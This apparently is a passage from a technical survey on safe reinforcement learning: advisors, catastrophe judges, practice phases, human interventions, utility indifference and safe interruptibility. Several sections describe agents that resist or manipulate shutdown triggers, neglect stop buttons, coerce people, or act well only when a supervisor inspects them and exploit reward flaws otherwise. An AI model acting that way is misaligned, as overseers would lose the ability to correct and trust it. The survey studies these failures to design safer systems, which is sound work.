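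Kosoy's general bound is much weaker than this estimate. Ignoring its constant, the bound is n^(−1/4), which is 43% at n = 30 and falls to 10% only at n = 10,000. The theorem proves that an agent can succeed where its advisor would almost certainly fail, but it gives little idea of the actual risk.

#### Why following the advisor would fail

A switching policy that uses the advisor as its baseline does badly in this example, whatever its trigger. If the policy switches only when the danger ends, it has the same high risk as the advisor alone. If the agent takes over immediately and can no longer delegate, it has to guess among 10 candidates and causes the catastrophe nine times out of ten.

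Waiting for a fixed time does not help either. Following the advisor for 10,000 steps carries only a 0.04% risk, but the advisor has less than one chance in 10,000 of typing any of the 10 candidates in that time, so the agent would know almost nothing new when it took over. The agent would have to wait hundreds of millions of steps for the advisor to type one, and the catastrophe would be expected long before then. The result would be even worse if δ rose during the wait, as it would for a spreading fire.

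Delegating one step at a time avoids both problems. The agent gets itself into a situation where the advisor's judgment is informative, asks for it, and continues immediately.

### The commit counterexample

Kosoy hoped to extend the theory beyond finite MDPs, but also gave a counterexample showing that a sane advisor is not enough in every environment. In it, the agent has three actions: a, b and "commit". Let m be the step at which it first commits. In world A, each reward between steps m and 2m is 1 with a probability equal to the share of a among the actions before m. In world B, the probability is the share of b instead. All rewards before m and after 2m are 0, and nothing the agent does after committing has any effect.

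In both worlds, the advisor tosses a coin to choose between a and b until the optimal policy would commit, and then commits. This advisor seems reasonable because no single toss is a trap. One wrong toss lowers the share of correct actions by 1/m, which reduces the reward over the following m steps by about one unit, a negligible loss over a long horizon. But about half of the tosses are wrong, and together they halve the reward.

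In world A, the best policy always plays a and commits at step m, which gives a value of γᵐ − γ²ᵐ. This value peaks at 1/4 when γᵐ = 1/2, which happens at step 693 for γ = 0.999. An agent that cannot tell the worlds apart plays a with some share f and gets at most f/4 in world A and (1 − f)/4 in world B. So for every γ, it gets at most 1/8, half the attainable value, in at least one of the worlds.

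Kosoy treats the two worlds as indistinguishable until the agent commits, although the advisor's timing can offer a clue. After a long run of a's, the optimal time to commit comes sooner in world A than in world B. But neither advisor would commit before step 693, and by then the agent's earlier actions have determined so much that it loses about 30% of the attainable value in at least one world. A longer horizon does not help, because the time to commit grows with it.

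The earlier theorem does not cover the example because the example's state has to include the number of times the agent has played each action. The number of relevant states therefore grows with the horizon, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed finite number. Kosoy considered also forbidding the advisor to cause small losses far in the future, but thought this condition might be too strict.

A switching policy's trigger has to come before the decisive actions, which may look harmless. If the trigger were the first reward, the agent would learn which world it was in only after it had committed. A signal at step 70 would be early enough, because an agent that divided its actions equally until then and chose correctly afterwards would get only 35 of its 693 actions wrong, a loss of about 5%. A designer therefore needs to check that the baseline's small losses do not add up to a large one before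 the trigger arrives.

### How competent the advisor has to be

The advisor's probability of entering a trap must be exactly zero. One critic pointed out that if the advisor takes a fatal action with a probability of one in a billion, nothing limits how often the agent takes it. Step 3 tests only whether the advisor's probability of taking an action is above zero, so the agent may take the fatal action every time. Kosoy agreed but thought it straightforward to extend the result to advisors whose probability of an unsafe action is far below ε. The designer would then have to know both probabilities to get the best regret bound.

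The advisor also has to know a great deal about the world, since no human can avoid a trap that gives no warning. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers a weaker guarantee. If the advisor acts sensibly on its own beliefs, and the agent trusts those beliefs to be well calibrated, the agent's performance approaches the best possible as judged by those beliefs. Kosoy argues that one can hardly expect more. The agent may still fall into a trap that the advisor did not know about, but building the agent would have been the advisor's best option.

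A more practical worry is that a person who is sane when working alone may not be sane when taking over from an AI, as with the half-built nuclear reactor. Kosoy conceded that the problem is real and proposed that the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning, which would count as part of the environment. If the advisor never starts a complicated project without first writing down an explanation, the agent would not be allowed to either, and its explanation would have to be one the advisor could have written.

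The critic replied that this amounts to making the AI transparent, which is itself a hard problem. Kosoy answered that transparency would follow from the advisor's habits, without a separate technique, but admitted that the diary is not a sufficient defence against manipulation, because the agent could write down every argument for a plan and none against it.

Another critic described an AI that builds a complicated gadget, which the advisor doesn't realise is a self-replicating robot. According to Kosoy, the advisor would not build something it did not understand, so the agent could not build it either. This works only if the agent's hypotheses describe the advisor's caution correctly. The critic suspected that the main difficulty was finding the right hypotheses, and that many more hypotheses would describe capable behaviour than behaviour that is both capable and safe. Kosoy expected little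 extra difficulty, because any AI powerful enough to matter would need detailed models of people anyway.

Kosoy also argued that delegation protects against a hypothesis that predicts everything correctly until some moment and then implies that the agent should take a disastrous action. At that moment the remaining hypotheses give different predictions of what the advisor would do, so the agent delegates, and the advisor's choice is evidence against the misleading hypothesis. The argument is sound if the true hypothesis is still one of those remaining. If the agent never had it or has already discarded it, the remaining hypotheses may all imply the disastrous action, and the agent will take it without delegating.

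## Learning from a judge or a practice phase

In Kosoy's scheme, the advisor must act well enough to avoid every trap. A judge has an easier task because it only has to recognise a catastrophe. If a judge is available before deployment, the learner can make its worst mistakes in invented or simulated situations, where they do no harm.

### A judge who recognises catastrophes

Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2019, first posted in 2016) considers an agent that acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of the agent's observations and actions, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle, such as a quality analyst, can look at any transcript and decide whether it is catastrophic. The transcripts may be invented, so training can start before the agent acts in the real world. The agent has no time to ask the oracle during a real episode, and a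 single catastrophe counts as complete failure.

The learner's goal is to earn as much as the best policy, within some class, that never makes a catastrophic decision. Christiano assumes that at least one policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. Given unlimited use of the oracle, any competent learning algorithm can then reach the goal by going through two steps before each real episode:

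1. Run the current policy in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
2. If one of them is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.

The real episode starts only when the search finds nothing, and by then the search has covered whatever is about to happen. The process ends because a competent learner makes a limited number of mistakes. According to Christiano, the learner reaches step 2 at most as many times as the time needed to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. For example, suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is safe, and discards each one the search catches. It will discard at most 999.

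The search makes this impractical. If an episode has 100 steps with two possible observations at each, there are about 10³⁰ observation sequences to try. Christiano therefore suggests replacing the search with an adversary, a second learning program that takes the place of the environment. The adversary earns +1 for a catastrophic transcript and −1 for any other, and the agent trains on each catastrophic one. The real episode starts once the agent has completed N practice games in a row without a catastrophe.

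Surviving 1,000 games is evidence that a policy fails against this adversary less than about 0.3% of the time. If the adversary makes every dangerous situation at least 10,000 times as common as it is in reality, the real risk is below about 3 in 10 million per episode. But the games provide no evidence about situations the adversary never creates. N has to be large because the agent gets another attempt after each defeat, and a policy that fails on average once in 100 games still has a 37% chance of surviving 100 in a row.

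Christiano thought that adversarial training had serious problems and could not work alone. Elsewhere, he imagined that each new kind of failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, so searching a thousand times longer would reveal only about ten more kinds. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes a practical attempt in which people used a software tool to search for mistakes in a classifier meant to filter out text describing injuries.

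### What counts as the agent's fault

In the comments on Christiano's post, Rohin Shah doubted that agents need special training against catastrophes. He argued that even a fairly weak agent would know enough to avoid them if it were corrigible, meaning that it accepted correction from its overseers. Wei Dai replied, and Shah agreed, that such training may be necessary to get a corrigible agent in the first place. Without it, an agent might seem corrigible throughout training and then use its intelligence for an unintended goal after deployment.

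Shah also objected to the assumption that some policy is always safe. If the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, some environment will produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does. Another commenter, rmoehn, pointed out that Christiano's oracle also judges the agent's actions, and said it should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and the agent's observations were plausible enough that it should have coped with them. Shah answered that the agent then learns to avoid only foreseeable catastrophes, which is weaker than the guarantee in the post, and that the post should state this as a requirement on the oracle. Rmoehn had already noted that an agent responsible for preventing every catastrophe would neglect its task to guard against them, and accepted Shah's point.

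Shah's point seems right, and it makes the judge's job harder, because the judge must understand what an agent knew to decide what it could have foreseen. Christiano expects a human judge to be enough only for weak systems. A powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human, so the judge should be a team of humans and AI that together are more competent than the system in training.

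### Choosing a policy in a practice phase

An idea of Jessica Taylor's, which *Online Learning 2* sets out, shows how practice can reveal rare catastrophes without an exhaustive search. The learner has K policies to choose from. In an exploration phase it may try any of them, including dangerous ones, because the trials take place in a simulation or human overseers merely evaluate the choices. It then selects one policy for deployment. On input x, policy i has a payoff of

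R(x, i) − C(x, i)/κ

where R is the reward, at most b, and C is the probability of a catastrophe. The number κ is the risk tolerance. If κ is one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs as much as a million units of reward.

The obvious method is to try each policy on inputs drawn from p, the distribution of inputs in deployment. To find a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ, a standard algorithm then needs a number of trials of order

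K · (b + 1/κ)² · ln(1/δ) / ε²

With ten policies, b = 1, κ = 10⁻⁶, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this is about 3 quadrillion, ignoring a constant factor. Most trials are uninformative because the dangerous inputs rarely come up.

#### The grain of truth

The learner can do better if it has some idea of where the danger lies. Let qᵢ be the distribution of inputs given that policy i has caused a catastrophe. The learner doesn't know qᵢ but has a guess, q̂ᵢ, which must contain a "grain of truth":

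q̂ᵢ(x) ≥ qᵢ(x)/M for every policy i and input x

The guess may put most of its probability on harmless inputs, as long as it assigns every dangerous input at least 1/M of the probability that input should have, where M is a known constant.

The learner measures reward on inputs drawn from p and risk on inputs drawn from q̂ᵢ. It uses importance weighting to correct for the difference between how often q̂ᵢ and p produce each input, as in the tests that compare a candidate policy with a baseline. Suppose a driving policy always crashes when a child runs into the road, which happens on one trip in a million, and never crashes otherwise. If the guess q̂ᵢ gives this situation a probability of 1%, the learner meets it about once in 100 trials. Each crash then counts as a penalty of 10⁻⁶/(0.01 · κ), which is 100 for κ = 10⁻⁶. The average penalty is 1% of 100, or 1, which equals the policy's true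 risk divided by κ.

The learner also caps each penalty at M(b + ε), which is 110 if M is 100. The cap never applies to a policy with an acceptable risk, because the grain of truth keeps every penalty below it. If a policy is too risky, the cap may reduce its average penalty, but never below b + ε. Since rewards are at most b, such a policy scores at most −ε. Taylor assumes that some policy has no risk, and that policy scores at least 0, so the cap cannot make the learner choose a policy that is too risky.

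Capping replaces the enormous 1/κ in the bound, so that the number of trials is of order

K · (b + M(b + ε))² · ln(1/δ) / ε²

In the example, this is about 37 million instead of 3 quadrillion, and making κ smaller does not increase it. A commenter pointed out that testing each policy many times on inputs from q̂ᵢ could give a similar result. If the dangerous inputs always cause a crash and M is 100, about 300 trials give a 95% chance of seeing a crash. According to the reply, the dependence on M² is almost certainly unnecessary, but Taylor's method can trade a small risk against reward, whereas the simpler test only looks for policies with no risk.

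This approach depends heavily on the guess q̂ᵢ. If q̂ᵢ gives the running child a probability of only one in a million, the learner will probably never see a crash in practice. Even on average, the cap reduces the policy's penalty to about 0.0001, so the policy appears almost harmless. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that finding a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and every input may be very difficult.

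### Learning where failures are likely

One way to predict an agent's failures is to learn from its past. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on records of an agent's earlier versions, which failed more often, and used it to pick difficult starting conditions for the finished agent. A typical simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 random trials, but using the network, they found a fall after about 33. In a driving simulator, the median number of trials needed to find a failure dropped from 1,000 to 5.

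They also used importance weighting to estimate the overall failure rate. The most efficient scheme samples each starting condition in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure probability. Relative to its natural frequency, a condition with a 1% chance of failure is thus sampled ten times as often as one with a 0.01% chance. A poor failure predictor makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it, as long as the predictor never rules out a condition that can cause failure. The method helps only if earlier versions of the agent failed in ways related to the final agent's failures.

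Researchers now apply importance weighting to language models, which can fail because of an unlucky random choice of words as well as an unusual input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 1,000 weighted samples usually gave about the same estimate of harmful output as 10,000 ordinary ones. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's parameters to make a chosen event more frequent, sample from the altered model and correct for the difference. They tested this method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. It was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for one family of events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, even counting the computation needed to alter the model.

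On the smaller of their two models, 128 samples were enough to estimate events rarer than 10⁻⁷ to within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes so many samples. Yang and colleagues also describe a problem they call under-coverage. Even if the altered model produces the event often, the estimate can be badly wrong if the model rarely produces some of the ways the event can happen.

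### Practising throughout the run

A later version of Taylor's idea has no separate practice phase. At each step, the learner draws one of its policies at random. An adversary sets the rewards and risks, knowing the probabilities but not the draw. The learner then tosses a biased coin. On heads, it checks the policy, which reveals the policy's reward and risk but earns no reward and does no harm. On tails, it follows the policy and receives the payoff without observing it. As before, at least one policy never carries any risk.

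The ideal probability of checking a policy with catastrophe risk C is C/(zκ), capped at 1, where z is the largest penalty the learner will accept in one step. If κ is one in a billion and z is 10, the learner should check a policy with a risk of one in a billion 10% of the time, and should always check one with a risk of one in 100 million. The learner doesn't know these probabilities, but it has overestimates whose total is too high by at most a constant factor.

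Both the regret and the number of checks then grow as T^(5/6), and neither depends on κ. Ignoring constants, the learner checks on 10% of a million steps and 1% of a trillion. The learner is safe because a risk-free policy exists with a total payoff of at least 0, so the learner's own total payoff is at least minus its regret. Since it can earn at most 1 per step, its risk penalties add up to at most T plus the regret. Even if the regret is as large as T, the expected number of catastrophes is at most 2κT, or 0.002 over a million steps when κ is one in a billion.

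The assumptions are demanding. The learner needs usable estimates of risks as small as one in a billion before it has seen a catastrophe. It must also be able to check a policy at any time without causing harm, so designers would need simulations or human reviewers. And a risk-free policy may not exist, since even doing nothing can be dangerous.

### The end of practice is also a trigger

When a learner moves from practice to deployment, control passes from a harmless arrangement to the policy it prefers, as in a switching policy. In Taylor's first version, the trigger is the end of a fixed number of trials, which the designer calculates in advance. Deployment starts then, whatever the learner has seen. This resembles going after 50 steps in the green-light example, except that the learner has used the wait to choose a better policy. In Christiano's version, the trigger is a completed search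 or a run of N games without a catastrophe. Either one is evidence about the policy, but it was collected before the real episode began, so it can't be used to tell whether the present situation is unlike all of the games.

Safety depends on how closely practice resembles deployment, unless the designer adds a statistical test before release or lets the agent ask an advisor afterwards. Taylor's learner requires p, the frequency of each input in deployment. If children run into the road a thousand times as often as p implies, the true risk is a thousand times the estimate. Similarly, according to *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, training a model to behave acceptably guarantees acceptable behaviour only on average, and not at all if deployment differs from training. The approach also assumes that practice is harmless, but *Online Learning 2* points out that an AI system that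 can escape from its simulation can do real damage while it explores.

For simulators, the effect of a mismatch can be calculated. Yarden As, Chengrui Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove that

cost in reality ≤ average cost in simulation + (γL / (1 − γ)) · average mismatch

The cost is a discounted total, for example of collisions. The mismatch is the distance between the next states that the simulator and reality produce, and L is the most that future cost can change per unit of distance between states. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, an average mismatch of 0.001 per step can add about 0.1 to the total cost. A policy that never collides in simulation could therefore collide in one of every ten real runs, if each run can have at most one collision and discounting is negligible.

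Nobody can measure the mismatch without data from the real system, so SPiDR estimates it. At each step, it runs several versions of the simulator with different physical properties and adds a penalty to the safety cost in proportion to how much their predictions differ. The policy then learns to stay where the predictions match. If the penalty is at least as large as the true effect of the mismatch, a policy that stays within its cost limit in simulation also does so in reality. Policies trained this way met their safety limits on two real robots at the first attempt. But if every version of the simulator leaves out the same thing, such as ice on the floor, their predictions will match and there will be no penalty. The guarantee also covers only the average cost.

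### Human intervention in Atari games

In an early experiment, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put a human judge between a learning agent and three Atari games. They declared one outcome in each game a catastrophe:

- in Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen
- in Space Invaders, shooting the player's own defensive barriers
- in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level

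For about four hours, a human watched every frame of the slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent received a penalty each time. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the human's decisions. Once it performed well on examples it hadn't been trained on, the human left, and the Blocker supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

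Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that had previously learned to seek out the catastrophe. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Road Runner was harder partly because dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for a long time, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen and wait in the corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably contained few such scenes. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the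 death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001. The Blocker had performed well on held-out examples of the agent's early play, but the agent kept learning and reached situations those examples did not cover.

When nothing blocked their actions, agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate despite large penalties. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot that catastrophic actions were bad. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3 as it continued to learn. An agent that forgets in this way has to cause the catastrophe again from time to time to relearn that it is bad, so the Blocker has to stay in place permanently.

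#### The cost of human attention

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time required as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The second factor was small only because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted about one per 100,000 observations. At that rate, the same training would have taken 110 days. A judge therefore takes longer to train when the agent is safer, just as a safer baseline provides less evidence about dangerous actions. Saunders and colleagues suggested agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a human is watching, and methods for calling the human only when the agent is near danger.

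### Newer ways of learning from interventions

Later work has automated more of the overseer's job. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a function to predict when a human would step in, and the agent requests help when the function's value is high. Requests become rarer as the agent's behaviour approaches the human's. The paper argues that this works better than asking only when the agent is uncertain, because an agent can be confident in a familiar state and still do something the human would not.

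*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A scheduler learns when to leave the arm to its own policy, when to steer it back towards a recorded demonstration and when to run a scripted routine. The scheduler occasionally withholds help for a short period to test the policy. These periods become longer after several successes in a row and shorter after a safety failure.

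| Method | Success rate | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human corrections only | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Automatic help, learned before training | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| Automatic help, learned during training | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The help was mainly meant to speed up learning, and a failed attempt usually wasted only time. Lin and colleagues still kept a human who could override the robot for safety. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, compares robots that rely on an operator's judgment with robots that learn when to ask for help, and finds that neither approach has been shown to detect every unsafe state.

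An agent may learn the wrong behavior even from a perfect record of interventions. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a lunar lander with an overseer who stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground. The lack of interventions showed that hovering was acceptable, but nothing in the training showed that the agent was supposed to land.

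Pronovost and colleagues address this problem by starting from an earlier policy that encodes some information about the task, and penalising both interventions and the KL divergence from that policy. Among the behaviours that avoid intervention, the agent then prefers those closest to the earlier policy. With this change the lander completed its task, and the method improved on the earlier policy across a range of overseers, including some who intervened rarely. The earlier policy does not have to be safe, since the interventions correct its dangerous behaviour, but it does have to encode what the task is.

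## Incentives to cause or prevent the trigger

The lunar lander that hovered to avoid being stopped had learned to influence when its overseer took control. An agent that switches policies at a trigger may also learn to influence that trigger, depending on where its baseline policy comes from.

If the baseline is a fixed rule that does no planning, such as hovering at two metres until a test is passed, the agent does not try to cause or prevent the trigger. The preferred policy might get more reward if it took over sooner, but it chooses no actions until the trigger has fired. A human baseline, or an imitation of one, may try to influence the trigger, since a tired pilot has a reason to hand over early.

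The situation is different if a single learner chooses the actions on both sides of the switch and maximises its total reward. Suppose it expects a value of 0.4 without the switch and 1 with it. If the switch happens with probability p, the expected value is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6p

The agent will therefore give up to 0.6 to guarantee a switch that would otherwise not happen, or up to 0.3 to raise the probability of a switch from 10% to 60%. It also gains by making the trigger occur earlier. If it earns 0.4 per step before the switch and 1 afterwards, and γ is 0.99, moving the trigger from step 100 to step 50 is worth 0.14. If the two values are reversed, as when the trigger switches the agent to a safe but less rewarding policy, the agent will give up to 0.6 to prevent the trigger.

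An agent does not always benefit from tampering with a trigger that also provides evidence. In the green-light example, tampering to turn on the light would benefit the agent only if it assigned the good world a probability above 0.88, but the light is meant to guard against that kind of overconfidence.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prefer removing an agent's incentive to tamper over penalising tampering. They argue that if designers only penalise it, an agent that stands to gain from tampering will search for methods that their definition of tampering leaves out.

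### Compensating the agent at the switch

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person who keeps a finger on a detonator while watching an AI. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator unless it expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off. Armstrong's method makes these expected utilities equal by adjusting the utility of one outcome.

Let V₀ be the agent's value without the switch, V₁ its value with the switch, and c a compensation that it receives at the switch. The agent is indifferent if V₁ + c = V₀, so

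c = V₀ − V₁ = 0.4 − 1 = −0.6

The expected value is then p · (1 − 0.6) + (1 − p) · 0.4, which is 0.4 for every p. The agent no longer gains anything by changing p, so it will not give up even a little reward to do so. Values are weighted averages over the whole future, so a single reward given at the switch must be −0.6/(1 − γ), or −60 at γ = 0.99, to have this effect.

The compensation must depend on the history at the time of the switch. Suppose it is fixed at −0.6 and the agent then discovers a way to earn 0.7 without switching. Switching is still worth 0.4, so the agent will give up as much as 0.3 to prevent the switch. Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this for a shutdown button. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will give up some reward to prevent the button press, and if it is too high, the agent will give up some reward to cause the press.

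Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply the idea to an agent that should maximise one reward, R, up to some time and another, R′, afterwards. At the switch, the agent receives

C(h) = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h)

Here h is the history, V*(R, h) is the highest value attainable under R, and V(R′, π, h) is the value the agent's own policy will earn under R′. The agent provably acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ afterwards. It does not prepare for the switch, because the compensation cancels any gain from preparing. For example, if preparation would raise the agent's later value from 0.8 to 1, the compensation would fall from −0.4 to −0.6.

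The main attraction of this method is that designers don't need to understand either reward. But the compensation must use the agent's own estimates, even if they are wrong. If designers believe the switch is worth 0.8 and set the compensation at −0.4, an agent that expects 1 still gains 0.2 by switching.

The calculation also fails if the agent becomes certain that the trigger will fire. V₀ is then an average over worlds that the agent considers impossible, so computing it means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong therefore recommends making the event depend on something like a quantum measurement, so that the agent is never certain of either outcome.

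### What an indifferent agent neglects

Arbital's *Utility indifference* says the agent should not cause the switch, should not prevent it, and should want to keep the switching mechanism working. Compensation does not make the agent want to keep the mechanism working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is about to write control software for construction machinery and will not do the little extra work needed to make the machines obey the stop button.

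Suppose the agent gains 0.001 by leaving out this feature if nobody presses the button, and loses 0.9 if somebody does. The compensation makes the agent's value after a press equal to its value without one, so the agent treats both cases as a gain of 0.001. Similarly, an indifferent agent with a safe baseline would not use any resources to repair the sensor that detects its trigger. It also would not save enough battery for the preferred policy to start safely.

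Indifference can also fail to stop an agent from causing the trigger. In another example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so the expected utility of only watching is 5. The agent can also build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The compensation then raises the utility after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin.

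Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might solve this problem, but consider the neglect of the shutdown mechanism harder to fix. Armstrong's random element would help with the coin because, if the button sometimes fails, designers can base the compensation after tails on what the agent earns after tails without a press, which is 0.

Other failures come from details of the compensation:

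- In one version in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), the agent receives what it would expect to earn from the moment it reaches the button. It may still take a route that avoids the button if that route earns more.
- *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that makes cars. If disabling the button happens to increase car production, compensation does not remove that incentive. The proposed remedy is to build the button so that tampering with it uses up resources the agent could spend on cars.
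- Armstrong and O'Rourke note that deleting the correction would not change the agent's expected reward, so the agent has no reason to keep it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full later value. With a 1% reduction, the correction in the example is −0.59, which leaves a slight preference for switching.

### Rewards that depend on an event

Sometimes designers want an event to determine what the agent is rewarded for, without giving the agent a reason to influence the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. Half the customers are adults, and judging by appearance is right two times out of three. The robot loses 1 point if it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of customers, corrects any wrong decision and deducts 1 point for it. Later, the robot gains 1 point for each drink it serves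 to someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for each drink it serves to someone without one.

The robot earns about 0.50 points per customer if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change its probability, whatever the history. Having a wristband is riggable, but designers can replace it in two ways:

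- They can make the drinks reward depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. The robot never has to follow this imagined policy, but somebody has to specify it and be able to predict its results. People also lose the ability to direct the robot through the actual wristband.
- They can count the drinks reward only for customers whom the human checks, and base it on their real age. This requires a check that the robot can neither influence nor predict.

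In both cases, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes to be adults.

A related method makes an agent act as if some unriggable event Z could not happen. The designers give the agent a constant reward c whenever Z happens, so its expected value is

P(Z) · c + (1 − P(Z)) · (expected reward if Z does not happen)

Since the agent cannot change P(Z) or c, it maximises only the last factor. If Z is "no human checks this customer", the robot behaves as though a human will check everyone. But the agent will also accept any bet that it wins only if Z does not happen, even if Z has a probability of 99% and losing the bet would be a disaster for everyone else. If the agent can influence Z, it will try to cause Z when c is high and prevent it when c is low.

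*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly has an agent plan in an imagined world where it has no direct reason to stop people from pressing its stop button, but indirect reasons remain. For example, an agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might coerce people into helping, perhaps starting by taking control of the button.

### Safe interruptibility

The methods described so far change the reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, instead ask which learning algorithms avoid the problem without compensation. Their example is a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down and takes it inside. Carrying therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers consider carrying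 more important.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, not as part of the environment. When an interruption signal arrives at step t, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θₜ and its own policy otherwise. An agent's policy is safely interruptible if, for every interruption policy and every rule for when to interrupt, some sequence θₜ that approaches 1 meets the following condition:

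After the histories that the interrupted agent produces, the value of following its own policy without further interruptions approaches the best attainable value.

In other words, interruptions may affect what the agent experiences, but in the long run they must not change what it tries to do.

Q-learning meets this condition in any finite communicating MDP, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Ordinary Sarsa, another standard algorithm, does not. Both repeatedly move their estimate for the last action towards a target:

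- Q-learning: (1 − γ)r + γ · (the highest Q-value of any action in the next state)
- Sarsa: (1 − γ)r + γ · (the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next)

Orseau and Armstrong compare Q-learning and Sarsa in an environment with two states and γ = 0.5. The agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 per step, or alternate between states and earn 1 per step. In the second state, an interruption forces an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, the update target for moving to the second state is 1. After an interruption, Q-learning still uses 1 because it assumes the best next action, but Sarsa uses 0.75 because it takes the forced action into account. If interruptions happen half the time, Sarsa's target averages at most 0.875. This is less than 0.9, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where it is never interrupted.

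A small change, called Safe Sarsa, corrects this by having the agent calculate its target with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action the interruption forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a program can compute.

A practical drawback of these results is that the agent must sometimes ignore an interruption signal to keep exploring. In one schedule, θₜ is 1 − 1/ln t, so the agent still ignores about 7% of signals at step one million. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safe. They also note that an agent should prepare for interruptions it knows about in advance, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m., and that this may require a different solution.

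### Which algorithms adapt to being overridden

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this analysis to other kinds of override. Its modified-action MDP is an ordinary MDP with an added function that gives the probability of each action being carried out, based on the agent's policy and the current state. It can describe the monitors that override a controller, as well as a damaged motor or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

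They compared four algorithms. Q-learning and "virtual Sarsa", which resembles Safe Sarsa, learn the policy that would be best without overrides. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for future overrides but not for an override of its current action. An evolution strategy, which tries variations of a policy and favours those that get the most reward, adapts to overrides in any way that increases reward.

In one experiment, the agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and a random 10% of the time it got the opposite of its choice. Completing the task properly earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 and 3. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If it exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced it to abort the real task, at a cost of 3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same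 result. The average rewards below follow from these figures:

| Algorithm | Chosen setting | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but has to abort | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

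An agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would have earned 1.8. Langlois and Everitt say the lowest-scoring agents are arguably the best, because those agents show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

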